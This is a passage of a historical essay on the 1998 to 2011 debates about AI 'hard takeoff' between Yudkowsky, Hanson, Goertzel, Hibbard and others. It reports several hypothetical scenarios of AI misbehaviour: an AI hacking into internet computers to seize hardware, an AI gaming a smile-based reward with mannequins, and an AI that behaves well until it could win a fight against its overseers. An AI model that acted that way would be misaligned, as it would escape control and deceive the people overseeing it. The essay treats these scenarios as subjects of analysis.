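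The argument continued without a break, and by 1 October Hanson had sent the list an economic model in which machines could replace human labour. In the model, growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages might fall as fast as computer prices. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (1998) set aside his "personal objections" and referred Hanson to someone else's paper on nanotechnology and international security, which he thought Hanson might find more convincing.

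## The SL4 list and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2007

In 1998 Yudkowsky was the only one of thirteen commenters to say clearly that superintelligence would follow very soon after human-level AI. By the summer of 2000 he had a mailing list and a nonprofit he could use to act on that belief.

### The Plan to Singularity

On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky decided to write down a complete route to the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) works backwards from the finished AI to a new programming language, called Flare, that volunteers could begin on. He set 2010 as a target rather than a forecast, with 2005 preferable, because he thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that AI was the best candidate for getting safely past it.

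This plan needed a takeoff that was fast and local. Yudkowsky defined success as having at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. An AI could do that only if it far surpassed human ability before anyone started a nanotechnological war, and only if it ended up stronger than the people it had to restrain. If AI took twenty years to pass through the human range, with everyone's systems improving together, a small charity's program would be one of thousands and unable to stop a war.

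Yudkowsky's first plan spread the work more widely than the organisation that came out of it did. In 1999 he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as free software, as they had done with the Linux operating system. He expected companies to adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and an industry to form around it and improve it for profit. In the final stage, a single team funded by a "Singularity Institute" would build the self-improving AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

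The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and in a note added afterwards Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. The institute would now have a private research team design the AI in three stages instead of working through free software, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. Yudkowsky explained that he understood self-improving AI better than before and thought it might take fewer resources, but he did not estimate how many fewer. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. His own design work may well have persuaded him. But he had expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers, and an organisation that small could hardly have carried on without believing that AI might take fewer resources.

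Yudkowsky also expected opposition. He wanted "no interference from politicians", and thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or even go underground, if a government tried to ban it. Members of the list debated this issue three years later.

SL4 opened in February 2000, five months before the institute. Its name indicated which ideas newcomers should already be able to discuss calmly, and the list was not meant for anyone who still objected to the very idea of a human-equivalent machine. The name did not imply any view about speed, and at least one of SL4's more persistent members took superintelligence seriously but expected it to arrive over decades.

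### The seed AI argument

By 2002 Yudkowsky had spread the case for a fast takeoff over several documents and messages. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers write a seed AI, which is less able than a human overall but has a built-in sense for computer code. Yudkowsky called this a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex. Humans have nothing like it, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to work pixel by pixel.
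2. Because of this sense, the AI comes to understand code well before it understands most of what humans know, including human language.
3. It uses that understanding to redesign itself.
4. The redesigned AI carries out the next redesign, so the improver improves along with the thing it is improving.
5. By the time the AI matches humans at everything else, it is already an expert at raising its own intelligence. It therefore spends very little time at human level.

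The fourth step is the point Yudkowsky had made against Hanson in 1998, that no earlier process had improved the thing doing the improving. In a message of February 2002, he called improvement of this kind "strong", in contrast to the "weak" self-improvement found in evolution and culture. He concluded that it was unsafe to assume either that the AI's growth would be at least exponential early on or that it would be at most exponential later.

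The fourth step is compatible with an AI that progresses slowly for years. The argument for a short takeoff relies on the fifth step, which depends on the second.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, disputed the second step. He was one of the few people on SL4 with a competing design. In June 2002, in a thread originally titled "How hard a Singularity?", he argued with someone who was evidently Yudkowsky about what an AI would learn first. His opponent thought it would obviously be code, since an AI "lives right next to source code" and can run as many experiments on it as it likes, while human language is "in another galaxy by comparison". Goertzel thought code was much harder. He argued that everyday talk draws on a great deal of experience but mostly involves simple reasoning, whereas programs are full of intricate logic, which is why most people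 can't write them. He expected an AI to pick up ways of thinking by working alongside people, as mathematics students learn to prove things by reading other people's proofs. It would therefore understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite itself.

The two men agreed about what would follow from each order. If code came first, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller. If language came first, humanity might have some time with AIs that it could talk to and that could not yet transform themselves. They had traced their disagreement about speed to a question that somebody could settle by building something, which almost never happened in these discussions. But neither had an AI that could do either thing, and each man's answer fitted the system he was trying to build. Goertzel also thought the other approach was very unlikely to produce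 a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

### "Hard takeoff fans"

Meanwhile, people were starting to use "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", which Vinge had used for kinds of event, as labels for kinds of people. Several members of the Extropians list discussed both at Extro5, the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference. Spike Jones, a regular poster who attended, later recalled the conversation as being about "various models for the singularity".

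That December, Jones (2001) started a thread on the Extropians list titled *how shall the singularity take off?* He wrote that a remark of Yudkowsky's had been bothering him for more than a week. Jones recalled it as "something like" a reference to people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model". His wording may be off, but if it is close, Yudkowsky was by then treating doubt about a hard takeoff as a failure to face facts.

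Jones thought the hard takeoff was perhaps the best-known model and wanted to explore alternatives, preferably with equations. He pointed out that the equation for growth might contain a term nobody knew about, because it had always been zero at the speeds seen so far. As an example, he asked "hard takeoff fans" to imagine a lesser AI, misguided but not necessarily hostile, that tried to halt the progress of the others. He reasoned that some humans want to turn back technology, so some machines might too, and they would be much better at it. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed ones. This scenario is a guess, supported only by the comparison with humans. The general point about unknown terms is still a good one, and it applies to Yudkowsky's forecast as much as to anybody's. A term that appears only at very high speeds could also make growth faster.

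Jones used the label again in April 2002, when he described the hardest takeoff he knew of and asked the "hard takeoff fans" whether he had it about right. In his scenario, an AI writes all the remaining software without human help in the last few minutes before the singularity, then moves every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that none of them notices. Jones thought that "Eliezer et al" favoured this scenario. Yudkowsky replied that any real superintelligence could do this, but that doing it to people without their consent would be wrong, and that he knew of only one person who had proposed it. He did not object to the "last few minutes" or to being addressed as a fan, though he may not have thought either worth correcting.

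Some people on the Extropians list still doubted that there would be a hard takeoff. Robert Bradbury expected humanity to take a thousand years or so to adapt, and wrote in May 2002 that this made a hard takeoff rather questionable, at least in the physical world. Eugen Leitl, a frequent contributor, partly agreed. He accepted that there are limits on how fast anything physical can grow, but thought that exponential growth would reach an astonishing scale anyway, and that it would "not take many years to dim the Sun" by building things around it. That scenario could reasonably count as either a hard or a soft takeoff.

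When Goertzel praised Ray Kurzweil for helping the public understand the singularity, Yudkowsky (2002) replied on SL4, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, that Kurzweil was talking about something else. Yudkowsky had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Kurzweil had also predicted superhuman AI for 2029, but expected another eleven years to pass before events began to exceed human comprehension. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the singularity was just "the ordinary progress of technology", with superhuman minds among its products.

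This criticism of Kurzweil has some force. If machines do the engineering and keep getting faster, someone who expects the old pace to continue needs to explain why. Hanson had offered an explanation in 1998, that the engineering gets harder at the same time, but Kurzweil, at least as Yudkowsky reports him, did not. Yudkowsky's message also described a "real concept of the Singularity", created by Vinge and "preserved here", on SL4, which included the claim that superhuman minds would change the pace of everything. Defining the Singularity this way treated people who expected steady progress more as having misunderstood the concept than as having a different forecast.

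Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil's smooth curves left nothing for anyone to do. If the singularity will arrive on schedule whatever happens, there is no reason to join an institute. He wrote that "We are people with a cause" and that Kurzweil was only a man with an idea. In a local takeoff a small group could be decisive, which would understandably appeal to activists. This appeal is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

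### Hibbard, Goertzel and regulation

In May 2003, a dispute over guidelines for safe AI became the clearest test of how much takeoff speed mattered. Yudkowsky had published the guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably act for humanity's good. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked them on SL4 and on a second list for AI researchers. Hibbard (2003) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation) that the most powerful AIs would belong to corporations and governments, which would give them goals such as profit and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement and government regulation could prevent this. He also thought the guidelines left their key words undefined, so any organisation could interpret them as it pleased.

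Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard had "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions he saw in the critique and rejected them all. The third was that there would be no seed AI, "no hard takeoff, no 'first' AI", and that everybody's systems would improve at about the same rate. Other assumptions were that AI morality is easy to specify and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Yudkowsky worried about "FOOMgoing AIs", an early use of "FOOM", which later became the standard nickname for a hard takeoff. He wrote that programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves were "not the kind of AI I worry about".

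On 23 May, two weeks into the argument, Goertzel suggested that the key division was between people who considered a hard takeoff "reasonably likely", through a radical insight in AI design, and people who expected to approach true AI gradually. Regulation and careful peer review, which Hibbard was exploring, might be useful in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute wrote made more sense for a hard one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", and remarked that this was not very reassuring.

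Hibbard accepted the framing and gave his own timetable. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away because nobody was making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, if it has never connected the word to the sight, sound or smell of one. He expected it to take years or decades more to get from those machines to the singularity, because difficult technical problems would remain even after the first signs of intelligence, and because using intelligence well requires judgement, which comes only from experience. Humans take decades to mature, and higher animals generally take longer than lower ones. He thought a superintelligence might learn faster but also need more experience.

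Hibbard did not discuss an objection to the second reason. Each human has to learn from scratch, but one AI could copy what another had learned, or gather experience in thousands of places at once. His argument works best for lessons about effects that take a long time to appear however many observers there are, such as how a policy affects a generation of children.

Hibbard then argued that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, regulation would be too late and not worth worrying about. If there was time, people would be frightened and politicians would act, and they would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. The two sides agreed on this reasoning, so Goertzel was right that their takeoff forecasts largely decided their politics.

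Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help, which he said no previous supporter of regulation had been able to do. Hibbard produced a draft within three days. It required any machine that could learn and perform more than a certain number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15, to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. The machine would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. The government could catch illegal projects by requiring powerful chips to stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and by recruiting informers among AI designers.

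Hibbard also listed developments that would upset the scheme. One was that Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of Hibbard's threshold. This closely resembles Goertzel's description of a hard takeoff, which would start with a radical insight rather than an enormous computer. Hibbard therefore more or less knew that his draft was a rule for a soft takeoff.

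Yudkowsky's main objection to the draft, which had little to do with speed, was that an AI that got its reward from human smiles could satisfy itself with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard quoted this in his answer of 30 May. He argued that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness meant loving families, good health, freedom and friends, just as a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

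This doesn't really answer the objection. An AI might understand what makes a family happy and still pursue whatever its recogniser scores as a happy face. A slow takeoff doesn't remove the problem either. The AI that Yudkowsky described behaves well for as long as it expects that it would lose a fight. It could do so throughout a takeoff lasting thirty years as easily as one lasting thirty minutes, although the slower takeoff would give inspectors much more time to detect the deception. So takeoff speed mattered less to the design of a safe AI than Goertzel had suggested.

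Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky conceded, and much of the heat in their argument came from a separate disagreement about democracy. Samantha Atkins, another member, thought that most people believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map, and that it was naive to trust them. Yudkowsky thought that members of Congress could not understand how little they knew. Hibbard found this contempt for ordinary people ominous and wrote that it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

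Hibbard thought that most SL4 members, like the institute, wanted AI left unregulated. This was an opponent's impression, and it concerned regulation rather than takeoff. The three men who did most to define the dispute over takeoff held three different views and were all still arguing on the list. Goertzel was still a critic seven years later. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) set out the institute's case for danger, which had a probable hard takeoff as one of its premises. He wrote that the case made sense if one accepted the premises, which he did not.

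### From hoping for the singularity to fearing it

Yudkowsky's opinion of the singularity changed a great deal in these years, and the change can be dated fairly closely from his writings. In the plan of 1999 and 2000, he treated nanotechnology as the threat and AI as the way to save people from it. He assumed his readers knew why a singularity was desirable, and he worried that people might try to stop it.

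In October 2000 Andrew Lias wrote to the Extropians mailing list that the approach of a singularity "scares the hell out of me", and that he would probably lobby to prevent or delay it if he could see a way. Leitl shared some of his concerns but was fairly relaxed, reasoning that he could die only once if it went badly and had a real chance of living forever if it was "softer". By the following April Leitl was angrier. He accused the people who wanted to build an AI that could bring about a singularity of playing Russian roulette, and asked them to "hold the horses until we're ready".

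In his reply of 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky treated AI as one of the existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity or its future, whereas he had earlier written as though it were simply the safe option. He argued that nobody could avoid all such risks, and that people who could not bear any of them would make bad choices. As an illustration, he compared a definite 20% risk with a gamble that offered a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The gamble carries an overall risk of about 59%, nearly three times as high, but a person who insists on complete safety will choose it. He suggested that a ban would push AI into secret laboratories, and he wanted Leitl to explain in detail why slowing down would reduce the risk.

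Six weeks later, on 15 June, Yudkowsky released version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length work on how to make an AI safe. It carried an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, although he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how an AI would develop.

By May 2003 the main worry had shifted from AI coming too late, as in the plan, to someone building one before anybody knew how to make it safe. In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". With enough computing power, he thought, somebody might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. He called his own theory of Friendly AI "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that this was alarming.

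Yudkowsky completed the change in June 2006, when he circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom. He described one of them, "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, so newcomers would now meet the subject in a book about catastrophes. But most of the change happened between 2000 and 2003. His message of April 2001 is about halfway, since he admits the risk there but still wants to go faster.

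Yudkowsky continued to believe in a hard takeoff through all of this, though his estimate of when it would happen changed. In January 2002 a correspondent reminded him that a year earlier he had put the singularity between 2008 and 2025. Yudkowsky didn't remember saying so, and now gave 2005 to 2020, most likely between 2008 and 2015. He already expected in 1998 that an AI would improve itself rapidly once it got going, and the same expectation appears in the plan and in the 2003 phrase "FOOMgoing AIs".

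This counts against the simple explanation that he believed in a hard takeoff because he wanted one. In 1999 he expected a fast takeoff to bring a fast rescue, but by 2003 he thought it would make a mistake fatal before anyone could correct it. If he had merely been hoping, he should have found reasons to expect something slower. A harder motive to rule out is that the belief made the institute important. In both versions, a few people who understood AI deeply enough would decide the outcome, so the institute still mattered after he changed his mind. The arguments for speed may also have seemed just as good to him afterwards because nothing had happened to test them.

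### The removal of Richard Loosemore

In August 2006 Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, from SL4. Loosemore later presented this as proof that the institute's circle suppressed dissent. If he was right, the ban matters to the history of views on takeoff, because a list that expels its critics will look increasingly unanimous. Readers can check what the argument was about in the archived messages.

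In the spring, during a discussion of whether one could criticise forecasts like Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky posted part of his other draft chapter, on errors of judgement. The excerpt covered an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken former student activist called Linda to 142 undergraduates. 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it is a standard warning for futurists because adding details to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely.

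Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, replied on 3 May that the students had probably made no mistake. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" as alternatives means the second to be a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky answered that this suggestion was very old and that experiments had refuted it many times. He had already described a case that it doesn't easily explain. Researchers asked one group how probable a deadly flood was, and another how probable an earthquake that causes a deadly flood was. The second group gave the higher probability, although neither had seen the other's question. Loosemore suggested that the first group hadn't thought of earthquakes, though he said his explanation would need testing. It is plausible, but close to what the fallacy is supposed to be, since adding a detail had made an event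 seem more likely.

By late August the argument had turned to credentials. Loosemore wrote that he had discussed these questions at length with psychologists who study reasoning, and named several who he believed would side with him. On 25 August Yudkowsky told the list that Loosemore had "no idea the field of heuristics and biases exists". He had looked up two of the names and found no papers in the field. He also pointed out that Loosemore, in describing how he had got one of the test questions wrong, had presented the textbook explanation of the error as an alternative to the textbook. This last point is strong, but the check of names was weaker, because Yudkowsky had not looked up Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who were also on Loosemore's list and do study human judgement.

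The next day Loosemore reposted his side of the argument in at least nine parts. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) broadened his criticism, asking whether AI researchers who believe that good thinking consists of calculating probabilities would even notice evidence that the human mind does something more powerful.

Yudkowsky ended a quarrel to which he was himself a party, and the two sides later gave different reasons for the ban. People who defended it said that Loosemore had been dishonest, in particular by claiming expertise in a subject he plainly did not know. Loosemore said that he had offered to let an outside expert, proposed by anyone on the list, decide the dispute, and that Yudkowsky banned him only then and soon afterwards told everyone to stop discussing it. He also said that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context. Some subscribers who thought Yudkowsky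 was right about the psychology still found the penalty excessive, and one of them pointed out that another member had misunderstood Gödel's theorem at great length for years without being banned.

Neither man mentions takeoff speed in these messages, and the complaint Loosemore pressed for years afterwards was about how the institute thought an AI's goals would work. He later wrote a chapter with Goertzel arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable. Removing him therefore cannot have made SL4 more uniform in its views on takeoff, except perhaps by discouraging other people from arguing with Yudkowsky about anything. One subscriber remembered that traffic on the list dropped for months after the ban and that many members moved to a new list Goertzel had set up.

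## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its reception, 2008 to 2011

By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were both writing for Overcoming Bias, where they resumed the argument they had begun on the Extropians list ten years earlier. They exchanged posts about it in June, then argued from mid-November into December, often with more than one post a day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 55 posts from the debate. Hanson wrote 28 of them, Yudkowsky wrote 24, Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Singularity Institute, wrote two, and the economist James Miller wrote one.

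On 18 November Hanson published a long list of points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact, thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky did not correct that figure in his reply. Near the end of the debate he wrote that a fast and local jump in an AI's ability was likely, and that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

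Hanson started on 12 November with four posts criticising a scenario that Yudkowsky had not yet defended. Yudkowsky replied with a post on method and then a history of life, beginning with the first molecule that copied itself. Hanson kept asking for the main claim, and at one point wrote out Yudkowsky's argument himself so that he could answer it. Yudkowsky preferred to go through the premises in order until they found one they disagreed on, because he thought that people who start from the conclusion tend to rationalise. He did not get to the takeoff itself until early December. Both men believed that rational people who know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing, so they spent several of the later posts on why they still did.

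### Hanson's case

Hanson began with the history of growth. He saw long periods of steady growth, interrupted perhaps four times by a much faster mode that appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next transition resembled the earlier ones, it would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to every month. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, so Hanson was predicting very fast growth, but expected the whole economy to speed up together.

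Four cases provide weak support for a forecast. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series didn't continue, and Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson next considered whether a small team could pull away from everyone else. He asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that a company called UberTool was seeking investment. UberTool had found a set of tools that could improve one another. It planned to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

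Hanson thought the American engineer Douglas Engelbart had come close. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he had years to exploit his lead. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed because he lacked a few insights, or that a glimpse of modern software would have helped him much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a project that isolates itself to keep its secrets loses access to most of what it needs.

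Engelbart's failure is good evidence that an early lead in self-improving tools is not enough to succeed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people still had to do the inventing when they used his tools.

Hanson then listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few big design choices. It shrinks if competitors buy parts from each other, follow common standards or can see what their rivals are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information, and expected the leaks to continue.

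Hanson's arguments reflected a view about how to choose abstractions, by which he meant concepts that ignore some details to highlight others. To judge how hard a hammer hits, one needs to know its length and the mass of its head, while to use it as a wall decoration, one needs to know its colour. To Hanson, neither description was "deeper", and the choice between them depended on the purpose. He relied on the abstractions economists use to study growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on many different cases over several decades. Yudkowsky relied on concepts that he had worked out himself and that hardly anybody else had used, so Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked.

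### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's central concept was optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms, for example, would almost never produce anything that moves. Evolution can find such improbable designs, but it takes millions of years to produce a complex one, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky thought the history of life made sense only as a history of changes in the process that searched for designs.

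Yudkowsky's main precedent for a fast takeoff was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have much the same brain anatomy, yet only humans build cities. He took this to suggest that general intelligence might have a threshold, and that a few last adjustments could turn a mediocre design into an extraordinary one. He called the evidence "only a light suggestion", since five million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to accumulate. He also took the comparison to suggest that one large mind is worth more than many small ones, because no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a scientist.

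He described four ways in which progress can suddenly speed up:

- Cascade: one development opens the way to another. Farming produced surplus food, the surplus supported cities, and people in cities invented writing.
- Cycle: the output of a process feeds back in as its input. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons.
- Insight: knowledge of how a problem is structured lets someone skip most of the search. The chess computer Deep Blue examined huge numbers of positions, while Kasparov understood regularities that made most of them irrelevant.
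- Recursion: the AI works on its own design, so the thing that makes the improvements is itself improved.

Yudkowsky illustrated cycles with the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor each led to about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. So a tiny change in a continuous process can determine whether it fizzles out or explodes. This is a good argument that a takeoff could come without warning, but a weaker guide to how long one would last. At a ratio of 1.0006, the intensity takes about 1,155 generations to double. Fermi's doubling time was short because a generation of neutrons took around a tenth of a second. If each generation were instead a week-long round of AI research, the same ratio would give a doubling time of 22 years.

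Yudkowsky thought recursion would break the old trends. He still held, as he had in 1998, that intelligence had never redesigned itself. He argued that evolution had rarely changed its own workings either, with sex among the few exceptions, so all the historical growth curves came from a more or less fixed optimiser. He asked readers to imagine a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that distance increases linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, distance grows exponentially. He thought an AI that rewrites itself would make a similar change to a curve that is already exponential.

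In early December Yudkowsky added some ways an AI could jump ahead with little or no recursion. In one example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet and gets 10,000 times as much hardware. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, its plans now take five years, and every later improvement applies to the larger system. Computers also run far faster than neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, so when a programmer got AI right, the hardware for very fast thought might already exist. But he thought the largest jump would come when an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

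Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's progress would either stall or accelerate very quickly. A smooth takeoff over years would need a law of diminishing returns that was "exactly right", which he thought unlikely.

This conclusion is much less secure than the arguments leading up to it. Suppose that the AI's rate of improvement is proportional to some power *p* of its ability, *y*:

dy/dt = c·yᵖ

If *p* is above 1, *y* reaches infinity in a finite time, and if *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. For any value of *p* between 0 and 1, which covers a wide range of diminishing returns, the AI keeps improving forever without exploding. When *p* is ½, for example, its ability eventually grows with the square of time. The constant *c* also matters, because even exponential growth can be slow.

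Phil Goetz, a frequent commenter, pointed out at the time that Yudkowsky had said nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and asked how he could then rule out one that took six months. Yudkowsky answered that his claim was about timescales. Machines could improve at any speed from imperceptible to instantaneous, he argued, and people would experience only a small part of that range as gradual, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside it. This is a better argument than the one about diminishing returns. Goetz replied that people would improve the AI at first, perhaps for many years, and that afterwards it would still need the human economy to build its parts. If so, improvement would start at a human pace, and anyone arguing for a fast takeoff has to explain how soon it would exceed that pace.

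### The dispute over locality

Hanson expected an economy that doubled every month, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the word "foom" suggests. They disagreed much more about whether a single project would account for the growth.

The difference is clearest in Hanson's own favourite scenario, which he described on 22 November. He thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, computer models copied in detail from scans of human brains. A project would find the revenue irresistible and start selling them as soon as they cost much less than the wages of the workers they replaced, even if this leaked its methods. Other firms would follow, and the economy would grow enormously without any one firm taking over. Yudkowsky hardly considered this an intelligence explosion, because he saw emulations as just people made of silicon and the scenario as "more of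 the same but faster".

Shulman's first guest post tried to get a local takeoff out of Hanson's assumptions. He let *s* stand for the research already done on emulation design, *h* for the hardware that the project has, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then:

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Research accumulates as fast as the emulated researchers work, and more research lets each unit of hardware support more of them. If the number of researchers per unit of hardware, *e*, rises in proportion to accumulated research, *s*, the project's knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it levels off, progress continues at a steady rate. In each case, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster. Shulman then supposed that a government gave the project much of its nation's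 computing capacity. A team that had needed thousands of human employees could suddenly run millions of copies of its best ones. Copying a researcher would then be cheaper than hiring one or collaborating with a rival, so the project would lose one of its main reasons to share.

The post exposed a weak point in Hanson's argument about small insights. Hanson had said that these insights come from a large community, and Shulman described how one project could contain such a community. But the model does not specify *e*(s), and Hanson expected the easy gains in efficiency to run out after a few orders of magnitude.

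Miller imagined a more expensive start, in which someone rented an enormous amount of computing power just to prove that an emulation could run, years before anyone could run one cheaply. Everyone would then know that cheap emulations were coming, and governments might spend trillions trying to develop them first. Even with plenty of warning, such a takeoff might still end with a single winner.

In the comments, the argument turned to war. Shulman thought that a state with a secure lead in emulations would have good reasons to disarm other states, and that only inspections or trust in the leader's motives could prevent an arms race. Hanson said this sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found it remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, answered "Yes." Hanson maintained that emulations would spread like any other technology that cuts costs, because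 firms and countries would profit from using them. Yudkowsky said that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and took this to mean that most fooms might be slow and harmless, and that anyone worried about a particular one should explain why it was an exception.

Yudkowsky found Hanson's comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He accepted all fifteen of Hanson's factors, but added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that this, together with the advantage that past success gives, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why an AI would benefit from past success any more than a human team with good tools would.

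Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation against history. He argued that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five major events in the fossil record, he counted perhaps two that fitted, and the arrival of human culture barely stood out. He added that writing hadn't caused farming, since few farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that population is a poor measure of how well evolution is searching. For example, if wolves evolve to hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, there may end up being fewer of them.

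The point about wolves is correct, but it leaves very little data to test the theory against. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect it to. Yudkowsky answered that he needed a close fit only for precise predictions, and that he was asking easy questions, such as whether rabbit fossils will turn up in Precambrian rock. He also counted as easy the question of whether the curves fall into the narrow range that would permit a soft takeoff, but he and Hanson disagreed about exactly that, and it still did not look easy after ten years of argument.

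The two also disagreed about how much an AI could gain from its rivals' knowledge. Yudkowsky expected early AIs to have such different designs that none could make much use of what another knew, so each would grow by itself. Hanson replied that new industries usually start with many incompatible designs and then settle on common standards, and that AIs able to share would beat those that couldn't. He still admired Lenat's CYC project for slowly accumulating everyday knowledge, but Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear CYC even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

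Their historical examples fit this disagreement fairly well. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes that made humans cleverer, so one lineage kept the whole advantage, whereas farmers' neighbours could copy farming. Whether an AI project resembles the human lineage or the first farmers depends on how much of its progress comes from within the project and how easily others can copy the rest, neither of which Hanson or Yudkowsky could estimate in 2008. Software is easy to copy once somebody steals it, which supports Hanson's view, but this hardly matters if the AI improves a thousandfold before the theft.

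### Jane Street, June 2011

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his forecast. In a 2010 post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson was still "pretty skeptical" that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But although he was the sceptic in the foom debate, he still thought it likely that growth would accelerate greatly and suddenly, that machines would do most of the thinking, and that their values would drift away from ours. "In this sense", he wrote, he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely".

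In late June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event held by Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The motion was about locality, meaning whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson reported the votes on his blog, and LessWrong readers discussed them in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

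| | Yudkowsky (for) | Hanson (against) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| After the debate | 32 | 33 | 65 |

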